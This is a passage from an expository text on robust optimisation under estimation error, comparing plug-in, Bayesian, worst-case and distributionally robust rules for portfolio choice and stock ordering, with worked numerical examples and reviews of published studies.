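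They also proved that no rule comes close to the best achievable regret on every individual problem. The proof uses two mirror-image problems, with one option slightly better in the first and the other slightly better in the second. A rule that leans towards one option does extremely well on the problem where that option is better. No single rule can match both leaning rules, and the ratio by which it falls short grows without limit as data accumulate.

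Still, the problems that suit a lower bound may be more common. Suppose chance decides which options have many observations, while the rest have one each. The upper bound has the better regret guarantee only if the well-measured options are exactly the worst ones. With ten options, five of them well measured, that happens for one of the 252 possible selections. This compares guarantees, not actual regrets, but Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. With two options, the lower and upper bounds were each best on half of the problems. As the number of options grew, the lower bound's share quickly approached 100%.

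Xiao and colleagues also found a criterion that favours pessimism. They divide the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the value of the best option. By this measure, the lower-bound rule is nearly optimal, and the other two rules can be arbitrarily worse. However, the division shrinks regret most when the best option is poorly measured, which is where the lower-bound rule does badly, so the result is partly built into the criterion.

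### When the decision-maker has a prior

If the prior is right, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean earns at least as much on average as any other rule. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves this against the plug-in rule, and the same argument works against a lower bound. Given the data, the average true value of each option is its posterior mean, so choosing the highest does at least as well as any other choice. This holds for every possible dataset, so it also holds on average across them. In simulations in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), with problems drawn from the prior, picking the highest estimate beat subtracting an uncertainty penalty first.

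Wanting to avoid large regret does not justify the penalty either. With two options whose posteriors are independent Gaussians, the regret from choosing either one depends on the difference between their values, and the spread of that difference is the same for both choices. The option with the higher posterior mean therefore has the lower chance of a regret above any given size. The calculation is harder with more options, but *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) also concludes that lower bounds are generally unsuitable for this purpose and proposes minimising a bound on the regret directly.

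Pulling estimates towards zero raises negative ones, so it can lead to a different choice from using lower bounds. Suppose the two estimates were −1.0 and −0.6, with the same standard errors as before, and the decision-maker had to pick one activity. A Bayesian with a prior variance below 0.86 would now choose activity one, because a noisy bad estimate is weak evidence that an option is bad. A decision-maker using lower bounds would choose activity two, whose bound is −0.8 against −1.8 for activity one, because the lower bound penalises noisy estimates.

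If the data come from doctors or managers who mostly chose options that worked, the rarely tried options are probably worse. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of the success of the lower bound in its example to this, since the rule in effect favours the options that the decision-makers preferred. A Bayesian can use the same information by giving rarely tried options a lower prior mean. If an experimenter assigned the sample sizes at random or to save money, they carry no information about value, and this reason for pessimism about rarely tried options disappears.

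## Worked example: a portfolio with estimated returns

Average returns on shares are hard to estimate. If a share's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5%, ten years of data still leave a standard error of 0.46% a month on its average, or about 5.5% a year. An investor who spreads money over many such shares therefore relies on many noisy estimates, and the mathematics is simple enough to work out exactly how much each rule earns.

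There are d risky assets and a riskless one, such as cash. The parameter θ holds the expected monthly excess returns, meaning returns above the riskless rate, and Σ is the covariance matrix of monthly returns. The investor chooses the fraction of wealth to put in each risky asset so as to maximise

θ'x − (γ/2)x'Σx,

where γ measures her aversion to risk. This is mean-variance choice, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. Suppose for now that she knows Σ and estimates θ by averaging n months of returns, so V = Σ/n.

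The Sharpe ratio of a portfolio is its expected excess return divided by its standard deviation. The highest Sharpe ratio any portfolio can reach is S = √(θ'Σ⁻¹θ), and its estimate is Ŝ = √(θ̂'Σ⁻¹θ̂).

### One portfolio at different scales

The plug-in portfolio is Σ⁻¹θ̂/γ. The set rule also subtracts κ√(x'Vx), and its solution takes four steps.

1. Let σ be the portfolio's standard deviation, √(x'Σx). Because V = Σ/n, the deduction equals κσ/√n, so it depends on the portfolio only through σ.
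2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a portfolio with standard deviation σ has an estimated return of at most Ŝσ. Only multiples of the plug-in portfolio reach this limit.
3. The objective is then (Ŝ − κ/√n)σ − (γ/2)σ². It is highest at σ = (Ŝ − κ/√n)/γ, or at zero if that is negative.
4. The plug-in portfolio has σ = Ŝ/γ, so the set rule holds the plug-in portfolio times 1 − κ/(√n·Ŝ).

The quadratic penalty is (λ/2)x'Σx/n, which has the same form as the risk term. It raises γ to γ + λ/n, so the investor holds the plug-in portfolio scaled by γ/(γ + λ/n). Both rules keep the risky assets in the same proportions and move money into cash.

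Robustness can raise or lower the investor's risky holdings, depending on how the problem is stated. *Sparsity Regularized and Robust Mean Variance Portfolio Selection Under Ellipsoidal Uncertainty* (Akkaya, Yayla and colleagues, 2026) minimises variance subject to a target return that the portfolio must reach for every θ in the ellipsoid. The solution is again a multiple of the plug-in portfolio, but the multiple is now greater than one, because the investor has to buy more risky assets to reach the target in the worst case. The problem has no solution once κ reaches √n·Ŝ. With κ = 1.645 and √n·Ŝ = 3.85, this investor holds 75% more than she would without the uncertainty set, while the investor with risk aversion γ holds 43% less.

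Akkaya and colleagues also penalise each asset held. In preliminary tests on share data, adding the ellipsoid improved risk-adjusted performance. Scaling a portfolio leaves its Sharpe ratio unchanged, so the gain presumably comes from a different choice of assets or from changes in scale over time.

### Ten assets and ten years of data

Take ten assets, 120 months of data and a true S of 0.2 a month, or about 0.7 a year. An investor who knows θ earns S²/(2γ) = 0.020/γ. The plug-in rule earns d/(2γn) less on average, leaving −0.022/γ. With γ = 3, these payoffs are 0.67% and −0.72% a month, so the plug-in investor would do better to leave all her money in cash.

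The best fixed scale is S²/(S² + d/n) = 0.32, by the earlier calculation for many noisy stakes. It earns 0.0065/γ, about a third of what an investor who knew the true expected returns would earn.

The size of the holdings under the set rule depends on √n·Ŝ. Its square averages nS² + d = 14.8, so √n·Ŝ is typically about 3.85. The last column of the table averages over repeated samples, so it accounts for the variation in Ŝ.

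| Radius κ | Share of the plug-in portfolio held when √n·Ŝ = 3.85 | Average payoff × γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −0.022 |
| 1 | 74% | −0.005 |
| 1.645 | 57% | 0.0016 |
| 2.6 | 32% | 0.0049 |
| 4.28 | 0% | 0.0011 |

A radius of 1.645 gives 95% confidence for one portfolio fixed in advance, and 4.28 gives it for all portfolios at once. Here, an investor using the first radius takes too much risk. An investor using the second holds nothing in about three samples out of four, and invests only when the estimates look unusually good. A radius of about 2.6 does much better than either, but it matches neither of the usual confidence statements, and the best radius would change with S or n.

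Even with κ = 2.6, the set rule earns only three-quarters as much as the best fixed scale, although it holds the same share in a typical sample. This is because Ŝ is a poor guide to S. If S were zero, √n·Ŝ would typically be about 3.2 instead of 3.85, and the standard deviation of √n·Ŝ from sample to sample is about 0.8. The set rule holds more when Ŝ is high, and most of the variation in Ŝ is noise.

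The penalty gives the best scale only when λ = γd/S², which is 250γ here, but the investor would have to guess S to use this weight. At the other extreme, λ = γ treats an uncertain mean like any other source of risk. A Bayesian with a flat prior uses this weight, since for her the next month's return has covariance Σ + Σ/n. She holds 99% of the plug-in portfolio, and her expected utility is −0.021/γ. This allowance for estimation risk is correct if the prior is right, but it hardly changes the decision.

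### When the covariance is estimated too

*Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* (Kan and Zhou, 2005) drops the assumption that Σ is known and derives exactly how much an investor loses by using estimates when returns are Gaussian. The inverse of the usual covariance estimate is too large on average, by a factor of n/(n − d − 2). With d = 10 assets and n = 120 months, that factor is 1.11, so the plug-in investor's average positions are 11% too big.

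The next table gives the average loss from each source, as a percentage of the payoff with perfect knowledge, for ten assets and S = 0.2. A loss above 100% means that holding cash would have been better.

| Months of data | Means only | Covariances only | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 417 | 43 | 387 | 847 |
| 120 | 208 | 14 | 75 | 298 |
| 480 | 52 | 3 | 4 | 59 |

Many studies treat Σ as known because errors in the means cause far larger losses than errors in Σ. The table supports this choice when the sample is long. With five years of data, the interaction between the two kinds of error causes nearly as much loss as errors in the means alone, because the inverse of the estimated Σ is inflated and magnifies every error in θ̂.

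Estimating Σ multiplies the best scale by

(n − d − 1)(n − d − 4)/(n(n − 2)),

which is 0.82 here. The best scale falls from 0.32 to 0.26 and its average payoff from 0.0065/γ to 0.0059/γ. An investor who makes this correction loses little from not knowing Σ. The plug-in investor does much worse, with an average payoff of −0.040/γ compared with −0.022/γ when Σ was known.

S is unknown, so Kan and Zhou estimate it from the same returns and plug it into the formula. They also add the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance, whose weights do not depend on the estimated means. An investor who knew the true parameters would have no use for this portfolio, but it helps when the parameters are estimated because its errors are only partly correlated with those of the plug-in portfolio.

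They compared these rules in simulations with Gaussian returns whose means and covariances matched those of ten size-sorted portfolios of New York shares from 1926 to 2003. The figures are average payoffs in per cent a month for γ = 3. The joint set in the fourth row follows Garlappi, Uppal and Wang and has 99% coverage.

| Rule | 120 months | 240 months | 480 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.419 |
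| Plug-in | −1.531 | −0.411 | 0.034 |
| Bayesian, flat prior | −1.130 | −0.323 | 0.055 |
| Joint set | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.040 |
| Estimated best scale | −0.007 | 0.102 | 0.194 |
| Estimated scale plus minimum-variance portfolio | −0.053 | 0.107 | 0.206 |

The joint set avoids the plug-in rule's losses in small samples by hardly investing. Forty years of data change this only slightly. The set's radius is about 4.9 standard errors and a typical √n·Ŝ in this simulation is about 4.7, so the joint-set rule still holds nothing in a typical sample. Kan and Zhou point out that it was not designed to maximise average payoff.

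With 120 months of data, estimating the scale does no better than using the joint set, and both do about as well as cash. Estimating the scale becomes worthwhile with longer samples. In a second simulation with 25 assets and a higher Sharpe ratio, the rule with the minimum-variance portfolio earned 0.60% a month from 120 months of data, compared with 0.07% for the joint set and −6.5% for the plug-in rule. The rules ranked in much the same order when returns had heavier tails than a Gaussian.

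### Tests on real returns

Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007), in *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*, apply maxmin over a set of priors to portfolio choice. The priors come from a confidence interval around the estimated expected returns, and the investor can be more doubtful about some groups of assets than about others. In their tests on real returns, the robust portfolios were more stable over time and had a higher out-of-sample Sharpe ratio than plug-in and Bayesian portfolios. This result is more favourable than the simulations but does not contradict them, because a rule can have a good Sharpe ratio and still earn little if it keeps most of the money in cash.

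Equal weights are a tougher comparison. An investor who puts the same amount into each asset estimates nothing, so she makes no estimation errors. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 models on seven sets of returns, including the plug-in rule and several extensions meant to reduce estimation error. None was consistently better than equal weights in Sharpe ratio, certainty-equivalent return (the riskless return that the investor would find equally good) or turnover.

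The worked example helps explain why equal weights can outperform a portfolio built from estimated means. At the best fixed scale, the estimated portfolio earns 0.0065/γ. A fixed portfolio with a Sharpe ratio of 0.114 earns the same if held in the right amount, so equal weights do better whenever their Sharpe ratio is more than 57% of the best possible. An investor using equal weights still has to decide how much to keep in cash, but that requires estimating the mean and variance of one portfolio instead of ten means.

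If Σ is known, the plug-in rule needs d/(S² − s²) months of data to overtake a fixed portfolio with Sharpe ratio s, held in the right amount. With 25 assets, S = 0.15 and s = 0.12, that is about 3,100 months. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* estimates around 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50, using parameters from the US stock market. Investors don't have 250 years of stable monthly returns, let alone 500, so waiting for more data won't make the plug-in rule competitive.

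Many funds must stay fully invested, so a robust rule moves them towards the minimum-variance portfolio rather than into cash. Their plug-in portfolio is the minimum-variance portfolio plus a set of bets whose holdings sum to zero. If V = Σ/n, a higher κ reduces the bets and leaves the minimum-variance part unchanged.

Lassance, Martín-Utrera and Simaan (2021), in *A Robust Approach to Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, study such mixtures. Their main point is that an estimated portfolio's true payoff varies greatly from sample to sample, as well as being low on average. For 25 portfolios of US shares, 120 months of data and γ = 3, two standard deviations either side of the plug-in rule's average payoff covers −12.4% to 0.94% a month. The standard deviation of this payoff is 29 times that of the minimum-variance portfolio's payoff.

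Lassance and colleagues choose the mixture that maximises the average payoff minus a multiple of the payoff's standard deviation. Compared with the mixture that maximises the average alone, it reduces the standard deviation by 21% and the average by 3.6%. The average falls so little because it is flat near its peak, which is also why robustness in general sacrifices little average performance. These two figures assume that the investor knows the ideal mixtures. When Lassance and colleagues estimated the mixtures from simulated non-Gaussian returns, their rule also had the higher average, because it was less exposed to errors in the mixing weight.

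In seven sets of real monthly returns, their portfolio had a higher certainty-equivalent return than the mixture chosen for average payoff alone, even after trading costs. It also beat equal weights and the minimum-variance portfolio on this measure in six of the seven sets. These results are better than those of the 14 models in the 2009 comparison, but they call for some caution because they come from one paper testing its own method.

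Smaller comparisons mostly favour robust rules as well. Georgantas (2018), in *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection*, tested five robust models against their ordinary versions on US returns from 2005 to 2016, and the robust versions did better on most measures. He notes that earlier comparisons had reached no dominant conclusion. His own test covers a single twelve-year period that includes the financial crisis, which favours cautious models.

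### Scherer's objection

If robust rules only scale a portfolio down, they may be an existing method renamed. Scherer (2007) made this criticism in *Can robust portfolio optimisation help to build better portfolios?* The book chapter *Robust Portfolio Optimisation and Estimation Error* states that robust optimisation is "equivalent to Bayesian shrinkage estimators" and adds nothing to them. It also states that the implied shrinkage is hard to control, and that performance depends largely on an uncertainty-aversion setting that nobody has a good way to choose.

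A prior can replace the penalty here, as it did in the two-activity example. With V = Σ/n and a prior N(0, cΣ) for θ, a Bayesian investor scales the plug-in portfolio by nc/(nc + 1), which gives the same portfolio as the penalty rule with λ = γ/c. The example's λ = 250γ corresponds to c = 0.004, a prior under which a typical asset's monthly Sharpe ratio is about 0.06, positive or negative. The set rule corresponds to a different c for each value of Ŝ, which helps explain the complaint that its shrinkage is hard to control.

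The main reply is that V need not be proportional to Σ. In *A practical guide to robust portfolio optimization*, Yin, Perchet and Soupé (2019) accept that when V is proportional to Σ, the robust rule only scales down the plug-in portfolio and leaves its proportions unchanged. They object that those proportions are the real problem. In *Geometric insights into robust portfolio construction*, Dalmeyer and Gebbie (2021) recount that Richard Michaud called mean-variance optimisation an "error maximiser" because it often produces unintuitive and unstable holdings.

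This example has two assets with the same volatility, a correlation of 0.9 and estimated monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.2 and 0.1. We measure each holding by the volatility it contributes, in units of 1/γ, and set n = 120.

| Rule | Asset one | Asset two |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Set, κ = 1, V = Σ/n | 0.38 | −0.28 |
| Set, κ = 1, V diagonal | 0.107 | 0.002 |

The plug-in rule shorts the second asset to hedge the first, even though the second asset's estimated return is positive. Dalmeyer and Gebbie discuss a bound on the angle between the holdings and the expected returns. The bound depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is 19 here and allows an angle of up to 64 degrees. The actual angle is 63 degrees. The diagonal matrix keeps the variances and drops the covariances, which in effect shrinks the correlation in Σ towards zero and removes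 almost all of the short position.

Yin and colleagues therefore recommend the diagonal matrix of variances. It leaves the volatilities in the risk model unchanged, whereas an identity matrix would distort them. (They also reject box sets, but on the basis of a formula in which a box penalises only the largest holding. The correct deduction is a sum over all the holdings.)

A diagonal V is hard to defend as a description of the errors, however. If two returns have a correlation of 0.9, so do the errors in their averages, and the difference between the averages is measured much more precisely than either one. In the example, that difference is about 2.4 standard errors from zero. The diagonal set ignores this information, which is the basis for the plug-in rule's long-short position. Investors may still prefer the diagonal set if they doubt that the correlation will stay at 0.9, or if their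 expected returns come from separate forecasts and not from past averages, because Σ/n does not account for either possibility.

Nor does a different V defeat the equivalence. Two equations show this for the penalty.

1. With any V, the penalty rule's portfolio satisfies θ̂ = γΣx + λVx.
2. A Bayesian with prior N(0, cΣ) and error covariance V has a posterior mean m that satisfies θ̂ = m + V(cΣ)⁻¹m. Her portfolio satisfies γΣx = m, so θ̂ = γΣx + (γ/c)Vx.

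The two conditions are the same when λ = γ/c. Changing V changes the direction of the robust portfolio and the Bayesian's portfolio in exactly the same way. Scherer's claim therefore holds more widely than the case Yin and colleagues criticise, provided that the Bayesian treats her posterior mean as exact and no inequality constraints restrict the holdings. If the investor cannot sell short, the equivalence still holds for V = Σ/n but generally fails for other matrices. Most real funds have such constraints, so in practice a robust portfolio may differ from every simple shrinkage portfolio, though that alone does not make it better.

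### Which error matrix works

In *Addressing Estimation Errors on Expected Asset Returns through Robust Portfolio Optimization*, Cornuéjols, Elçi and Patil test diagonal error matrices with short sales banned and a cap on variance. They first prove that, however bad the estimate, some diagonal matrix and some κ lead to a portfolio as close to the best one as desired. Constructing that matrix requires already knowing the best portfolio, so an investor can't use the theorem to choose one. The theorem does show that a freely chosen error matrix can produce almost any answer, which is a reason to want evidence for a particular choice.

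For that evidence they treated the historical means and covariances of several sets of US industry returns as the true values and drew 24 months of artificial returns from them. They built the robust and plug-in portfolios from those returns, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The plug-in portfolio's true expected return falls short of the best possible one, and the table gives the share of that gap that the robust portfolio closed, averaged over the monthly data sets. A negative number means robustness lowered the return.

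| Diagonal of the error matrix | Low risk cap | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variances | 0.5% | −1.7% | −4.6% | −7.1% |
| All equal | 2.8% | 2.7% | 1.0% | −1.0% |
| Inverse variances | 3.5% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Of the three matrices, the matrix of variances is the closest to the real errors, but it performed worst. The matrix that performed best treats the most volatile assets as the best measured, when they are the worst measured. Cornuéjols and colleagues motivate it by the idea that volatile assets should have higher expected returns. With this matrix, the robust portfolio holds more of those assets, and in their data it reached the risk cap more often. The gain therefore seems to come from a belief about returns that is implicit in the uncertainty set. An investor who holds that belief could put it directly in her prior.

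The order reverses on the Sharpe ratio. With monthly data and a medium cap, the matrix of variances has a ratio of 0.146, the inverse variances 0.143 and the plug-in rule 0.142. The minimum-variance portfolio has the highest, 0.174. In these experiments robustness improved slightly on the plug-in rule, and the best settings for κ came from a search that compared results under the true parameters. The most consistent benefit of robustness was stability. With inverse variances and a medium cap, the standard deviation of the true expected return across samples fell from 0.039% to 0.030% a month, while the mean rose from 1.030% to 1.035%.

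Yin and colleagues avoid such a search by setting κ to half the assets' average Sharpe ratio, which gives 0.23 for a long-run average of 0.46. In simulations with 3 to 21 asset classes, this appeared to be enough to cancel the estimated returns on the 40% of independent portfolios with the least variance, which are the ones the plug-in rule overuses. But they use the variance of returns as the error matrix without dividing it by the length of the sample. If the Sharpe ratios are annual, 0.23 amounts to 0.7 standard errors with ten years of data and 1.6 with fifty. The rule therefore reduces positions by about as much after fifty years as after ten, so it is more a fixed discount on all estimates than a response to their errors.

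*Robust Portfolio Selection Problems* (Ghahtarani, Saif and Ghasemi, 2021) reviews 142 articles and reports that many practitioners find worst-case methods too pessimistic. One remedy it describes requires the adjustments to expected returns to cancel out, so lowering some means raising others. This makes sense for a fully invested fund, because lowering every return by the same amount would not change which portfolio is best.

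### Making a Bayesian portfolio robust

An investor can also shrink her estimates first and then guard against the errors that remain. In ordinary portfolio choice, the Black–Litterman model, which combines past returns with an expert's views, is a special case of the Bayesian approach. Schöttle, Werner and Zagst (2010), in *Comparison and robustification of Bayes and Black-Litterman models*, show that the two lead to rather different problems once an uncertainty set is added. This is presumably because the robust rule needs a measure of the remaining uncertainty as well as a best estimate.

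Out of sample, adding robustness to a Bayesian portfolio has brought no significant further improvement, even though adding it to the plug-in rule often helps. The worked example suggests that this is because a Bayesian with the right prior already holds the best fraction of the plug-in portfolio, 32%. Her posterior covariance is 0.32 times Σ/n. At the typical √n·Ŝ of 3.85, a set around her posterior mean with κ = 0.5 reduces the holding to 25% and lowers the average payoff by about 5%. With κ = 1.645, which turned the plug-in rule's loss into a small gain, her holding falls to 8% and her average payoff falls by more than half.

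The extra protection helps if the prior is too optimistic. Suppose the investor believes that S is 0.4 when it is 0.2. She then holds 66% of the plug-in portfolio and earns −0.0004/γ on average, slightly less than cash would. An uncertainty set with κ = 0.5 around her posterior mean cuts the holding to 55% and raises the average payoff to 0.003/γ. An investor who correctly believed that S was 0.2 would do better still without a set.

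## Non-linear payoffs and errors that are not Gaussian

A portfolio's expected return is linear in the unknown means, so its worst value over an ellipsoid has an exact formula. Many payoffs are non-linear. A shop's profit, for example, rises with average demand but levels off once the shop runs out of stock. Let J(x, θ) be the payoff of decision x under parameter θ, and suppose J is smooth in θ.

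### The linearised penalty

1. Near the estimate, J(x, θ) is approximately J(x, θ̂) + g'(θ − θ̂), where the gradient g lists how fast the payoff changes with each component of θ at θ̂.
2. This expression is linear in θ, so the earlier derivation applies with g in place of x.
3. The worst value over the ellipsoid is approximately J(x, θ̂) − κ√(g'Vg).

The square root is approximately the standard error of the estimated payoff, so the rule still subtracts κ standard errors. If the payoff is θ'x − c(x), then g = x and the formula reduces to the earlier exact one. Replacing x with g in the entropy penalty gives (λ/2)g'Vg.

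Engineers use this approximation when each evaluation of J requires solving a differential equation, because an exact worst case would need a separate search over θ for every candidate design. *A Certified Model Reduction Approach for Robust Parameter Optimization with PDE Constraints* (2017) points out that the square root has a kink wherever g is zero. Software for smooth problems may struggle there, so the user should check that the solution is not at such a point. For a box, a sum of absolute values replaces the square root. *Robust Optimization Approaches for the Design of an Electric Machine* (2017) uses both versions and notes that the ellipsoidal one may not optimise the worst case over the box.

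### Ordering stock when the mean demand is an estimate

A shop buys units at 2, sells them at 10 and throws away what it does not sell. Daily demand is Gaussian with a known standard deviation of 20 and an unknown mean θ. Demand averaged 100 over ten past days, and the standard error of that average is 20/√10 ≈ 6.3.

If the shop knew θ, it would add units until the chance of selling the last one fell to 20%, where the expected revenue of 2 equals the cost. That order is θ plus a safety stock of 0.84 × 20 = 16.8, so the plug-in order is 116.8.

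A Bayesian with a flat prior averages over the posterior for θ, which has variance 400/10 = 40. For her, tomorrow's demand has mean 100 and variance 400 + 40 = 440. This multiplies the safety stock by √(1 + 1/n), which is 1.049 for n = 10, so she orders 117.7.

The worst-case order moves in the opposite direction. Raising θ by one unit raises expected profit by 10 times the probability that the shop has stock left over. This is positive for every order, so the worst θ is always the lower end of the interval. For κ = 1.645, the lower end is 89.6 and the best order is 106.4. The linearised rule gives a similar order, 105.0.

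| Rule | Order | Profit if θ = 89.6 | Profit if θ = 100 | Profit if θ = 110.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 116.8 | 654 | 744 | 819 |
| Average over the posterior | 117.7 | 653 | 744 | 820 |
| Worst case, κ = 1.645 | 106.4 | 661 | 735 | 790 |

The Bayesian rule orders more because a missed sale costs 8 and an unsold unit costs only 2, so a wider spread of possible demand calls for more stock. The worst-case rule orders less because low average demand is bad for the shop whatever it orders. Compared with the Bayesian order, the worst-case order gains 7 when demand is low and loses 30 when demand is high.

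If the true mean is 100, the plug-in order earns an average profit of about 741 across repeated ten-day samples. Averaging over the posterior earns 0.05 more, and the worst-case rule earns 9.5 less.

### Where the linearised penalty fails

The shop's profit on any day equals 8 times demand, minus 2 for each unsold unit and 8 for each missed sale. The order does not affect the first term, so a manager might leave it out and minimise the cost of ordering too much or too little. This leaves the plug-in and Bayesian orders unchanged but raises the worst-case order from 106.4 to 117.6, because a higher θ no longer improves the payoff by itself and the worst θ can be at either end of the interval. This cost differs from regret only by a constant, so 117.6 also minimises the largest regret over the interval. An analyst using a worst-case rule should therefore choose the payoff's terms carefully.

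The linearised rule fails in this version of the problem. The plug-in order minimises the expected cost, and at that order a small change in θ has no first-order effect on the cost, so g is zero. The linearised deduction is therefore zero, and the rule gives an order of 116.8 for every κ. The worst-case expected cost under the rule is 56.0, but the expected cost of that order reaches 64.6 at θ = 110.4.

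The same failure can change the choice between designs. Suppose one design, tuned to the estimate, earns 1 − (θ − θ̂)², while another earns 0.9 for any θ. The linearised rule selects the tuned design for every κ. With a standard error of 0.5 and κ = 1, that design can earn as little as 0.75 within the uncertainty set, which is less than the 0.9 from the other design.

Large estimation errors make the linearised rule inaccurate even where g is not zero, because the tangent is accurate only near θ̂. Suppose an activity pays e^θ per unit, with θ̂ = 0 and a standard error of 0.8. For κ = 1.645, the linearised worst payoff is 1 − 1.32 = −0.32, while the true one is e^−1.32 = 0.27. The rule is too cautious for a convex payoff, which lies above its tangent, and not cautious enough for a concave one. As data accumulate, the approximation error shrinks like 1/n and the deduction like 1/√n, so the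 error becomes small relative to the deduction except where g is close to zero.

Adding the second derivatives H of the payoff fixes much of this. The worst case is then the minimum of g'δ + ½δ'Hδ over errors δ inside the ellipsoid. This trust-region problem can be solved exactly even when H makes the function non-convex. The worst error satisfies (H + μV⁻¹)δ = −g, where μ ≥ 0 is large enough to make H + μV⁻¹ positive semidefinite and is zero if δ lies strictly inside the ellipsoid. The resulting deduction has no closed formula, so the designer has to optimise over x, δ and μ together.

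### Uncertainty about the whole distribution

The shop also assumed that demand was Gaussian. Distributionally robust optimisation drops this kind of assumption and lets the opponent choose the whole distribution of outcomes from an ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field and sorts the common ambiguity sets by how they limit the opponent.

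*Moment sets* limit the mean and the covariance. Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper on stock ordering, often regarded as the first in the field, assumes that the shop knows only the mean and variance of demand. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the shop orders 115 under Scarf's rule and 116.8 if it assumes Gaussian demand. If demand is in fact Gaussian, using Scarf's rule lowers the shop's expected profit from 744 by about 0.2.

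Under the distribution behind this order, demand is 90 on 80% of days and 140 on the rest. A shop could easily rule this out from a year of sales records, but a moment set includes it because its mean and variance match the estimates. More data improve those estimates but don't remove such distributions from the set, so the order stays at 115 even with unlimited data.

Delage and Ye (2010) allowed for errors in the estimated moments. In their set, the mean lies in an ellipsoid around its estimate, and the second moments around that estimate are at most a multiple of the estimated covariance. They showed how to size both limits so that the set contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence. For a linear payoff, only the mean matters, so the rule is usually the same as with the ellipsoid for θ.

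Moment sets are still used for payoffs that depend on the tail of the distribution. *Conditional value-at-risk under reward-penalty mechanism with applications to robust portfolio management* (Cai, Mao and Song, 2026) combines an ellipsoid for the mean with a limit on the total error in the covariance matrix. It minimises a portfolio's worst-case conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in its worst outcomes, including the manager's bonuses and penalties. If only the mean and variance are known, the average return in the worst 5% of cases can be as low as 4.36 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2.06 for a Gaussian.

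*Divergence balls* contain every distribution within some distance r of a reference, measured by relative entropy or a similar quantity. If the payoff is bounded, its worst-case mean over a small relative-entropy ball is approximately

mean − √(2r) × standard deviation.

For a linear payoff and a Gaussian reference, this is the exact formula derived earlier. Setting r = κ²/(2n) makes the deduction κ standard errors, or κ times the standard deviation over √n. The analyst can apply this deduction to a non-linear payoff without fitting a parametric model. Lam proved in 2019 that a ball of this kind gives the least conservative valid confidence bound on the expected payoff for large samples, if relative entropy is measured in the reverse direction and the radius shrinks like 1/n.

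Another reason to use the ball is that taking the worst case over it always keeps the problem concave, whereas subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation directly can make the problem non-concave and intractable.

A *Wasserstein ball* contains all distributions within a given distance, the radius, of a reference distribution. The type-1 distance is the smallest average distance over which probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Distributions in the ball can therefore give probability to outcomes that never occurred in the data, which those in a relative-entropy ball around the observed outcomes cannot. The worst-case mean payoff is at least the mean under the reference minus the radius times the steepest slope of the payoff with respect to the outcome. This bound is exact if the payoff is concave and outcomes can take any value.

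If the payoff is linear in the outcomes, its slope is x, and the deduction is a multiple of |x|. An ellipsoid whose V is a multiple of the identity matrix gives the same deduction. An investor who uses this set with ordinary distance therefore ignores differences in volatility between assets.

The shop's profit rises by 10 for each extra unit of demand until the stock runs out, and then stays flat, so the steepest slope is 10 for any order. The deduction is therefore the same for every order and does not change the decision. Gotoh and colleagues found this in their own inventory model, where the ordinary solution stays optimal over a large range of radii, and they doubt that this set suits the problem. The type-2 distance averages the squares of the distances. For smooth payoffs, it replaces the steepest slope with the root-mean-square slope, which usually depends on the decision.

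According to the survey, many of these worst-case problems become finite convex programmes, which standard software can solve. For Wasserstein balls, this holds if the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions. Sets that also limit third and higher moments generally make the problem intractable.

### A game with a Gaussian solution

*Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2019) gives a case where an opponent who may choose any distribution near a Gaussian does best by choosing another Gaussian. A statistician estimates an unknown vector from a noisy linear measurement and wants a small mean squared error. The opponent chooses the prior and the noise distribution, independent of each other, from type-2 Wasserstein balls around Gaussians. The game has an equilibrium,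 in which the opponent plays Gaussian distributions and the statistician's best estimator is a linear function of the data plus a constant. Solving a convex programme gives both. The result also holds if the reference distributions are elliptical, meaning that their density is constant on ellipsoids.

For a single activity, the solution is easy to work out. Let the reference prior have mean zero and standard deviation τ, and let the estimate have standard error s. The type-2 distance between two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean is the difference between their standard deviations. The mean squared error rises with both standard deviations, so the opponent makes each as large as the ball allows. The best estimate of θ is then

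θ̂ × (τ + a)²/((τ + a)² + (s + b)²),

where a and b are the radii of the balls for the prior and the noise. With the quadratic cost of the running example, this is also the best stake.

For activity one, θ̂ = 1.0 and s = 0.8, and the prior has τ = 0.5. A Bayesian who trusts both the prior and the noise distribution takes a stake of 0.28. If she doubts the prior (a = 0.2), the stake rises to 0.43. If she doubts the noise distribution (b = 0.2), it falls to 0.20. Robustness can therefore raise or lower the stake, depending on which distribution she distrusts, whereas increasing κ in the set rule can only lower it.

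### Parameters that must be positive

Prices, costs and demands are positive, but a large ellipsoid or box can contain zero and negative values. Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, show two problems that arise once the ellipsoid contains the origin. A rule that may do nothing does nothing, as before. If instead the plan x must be non-negative and satisfy a'x ≥ b for uncertain a and some positive b, no plan is feasible. Restricting the set to non-negative values does not help, because the set still contains the origin.

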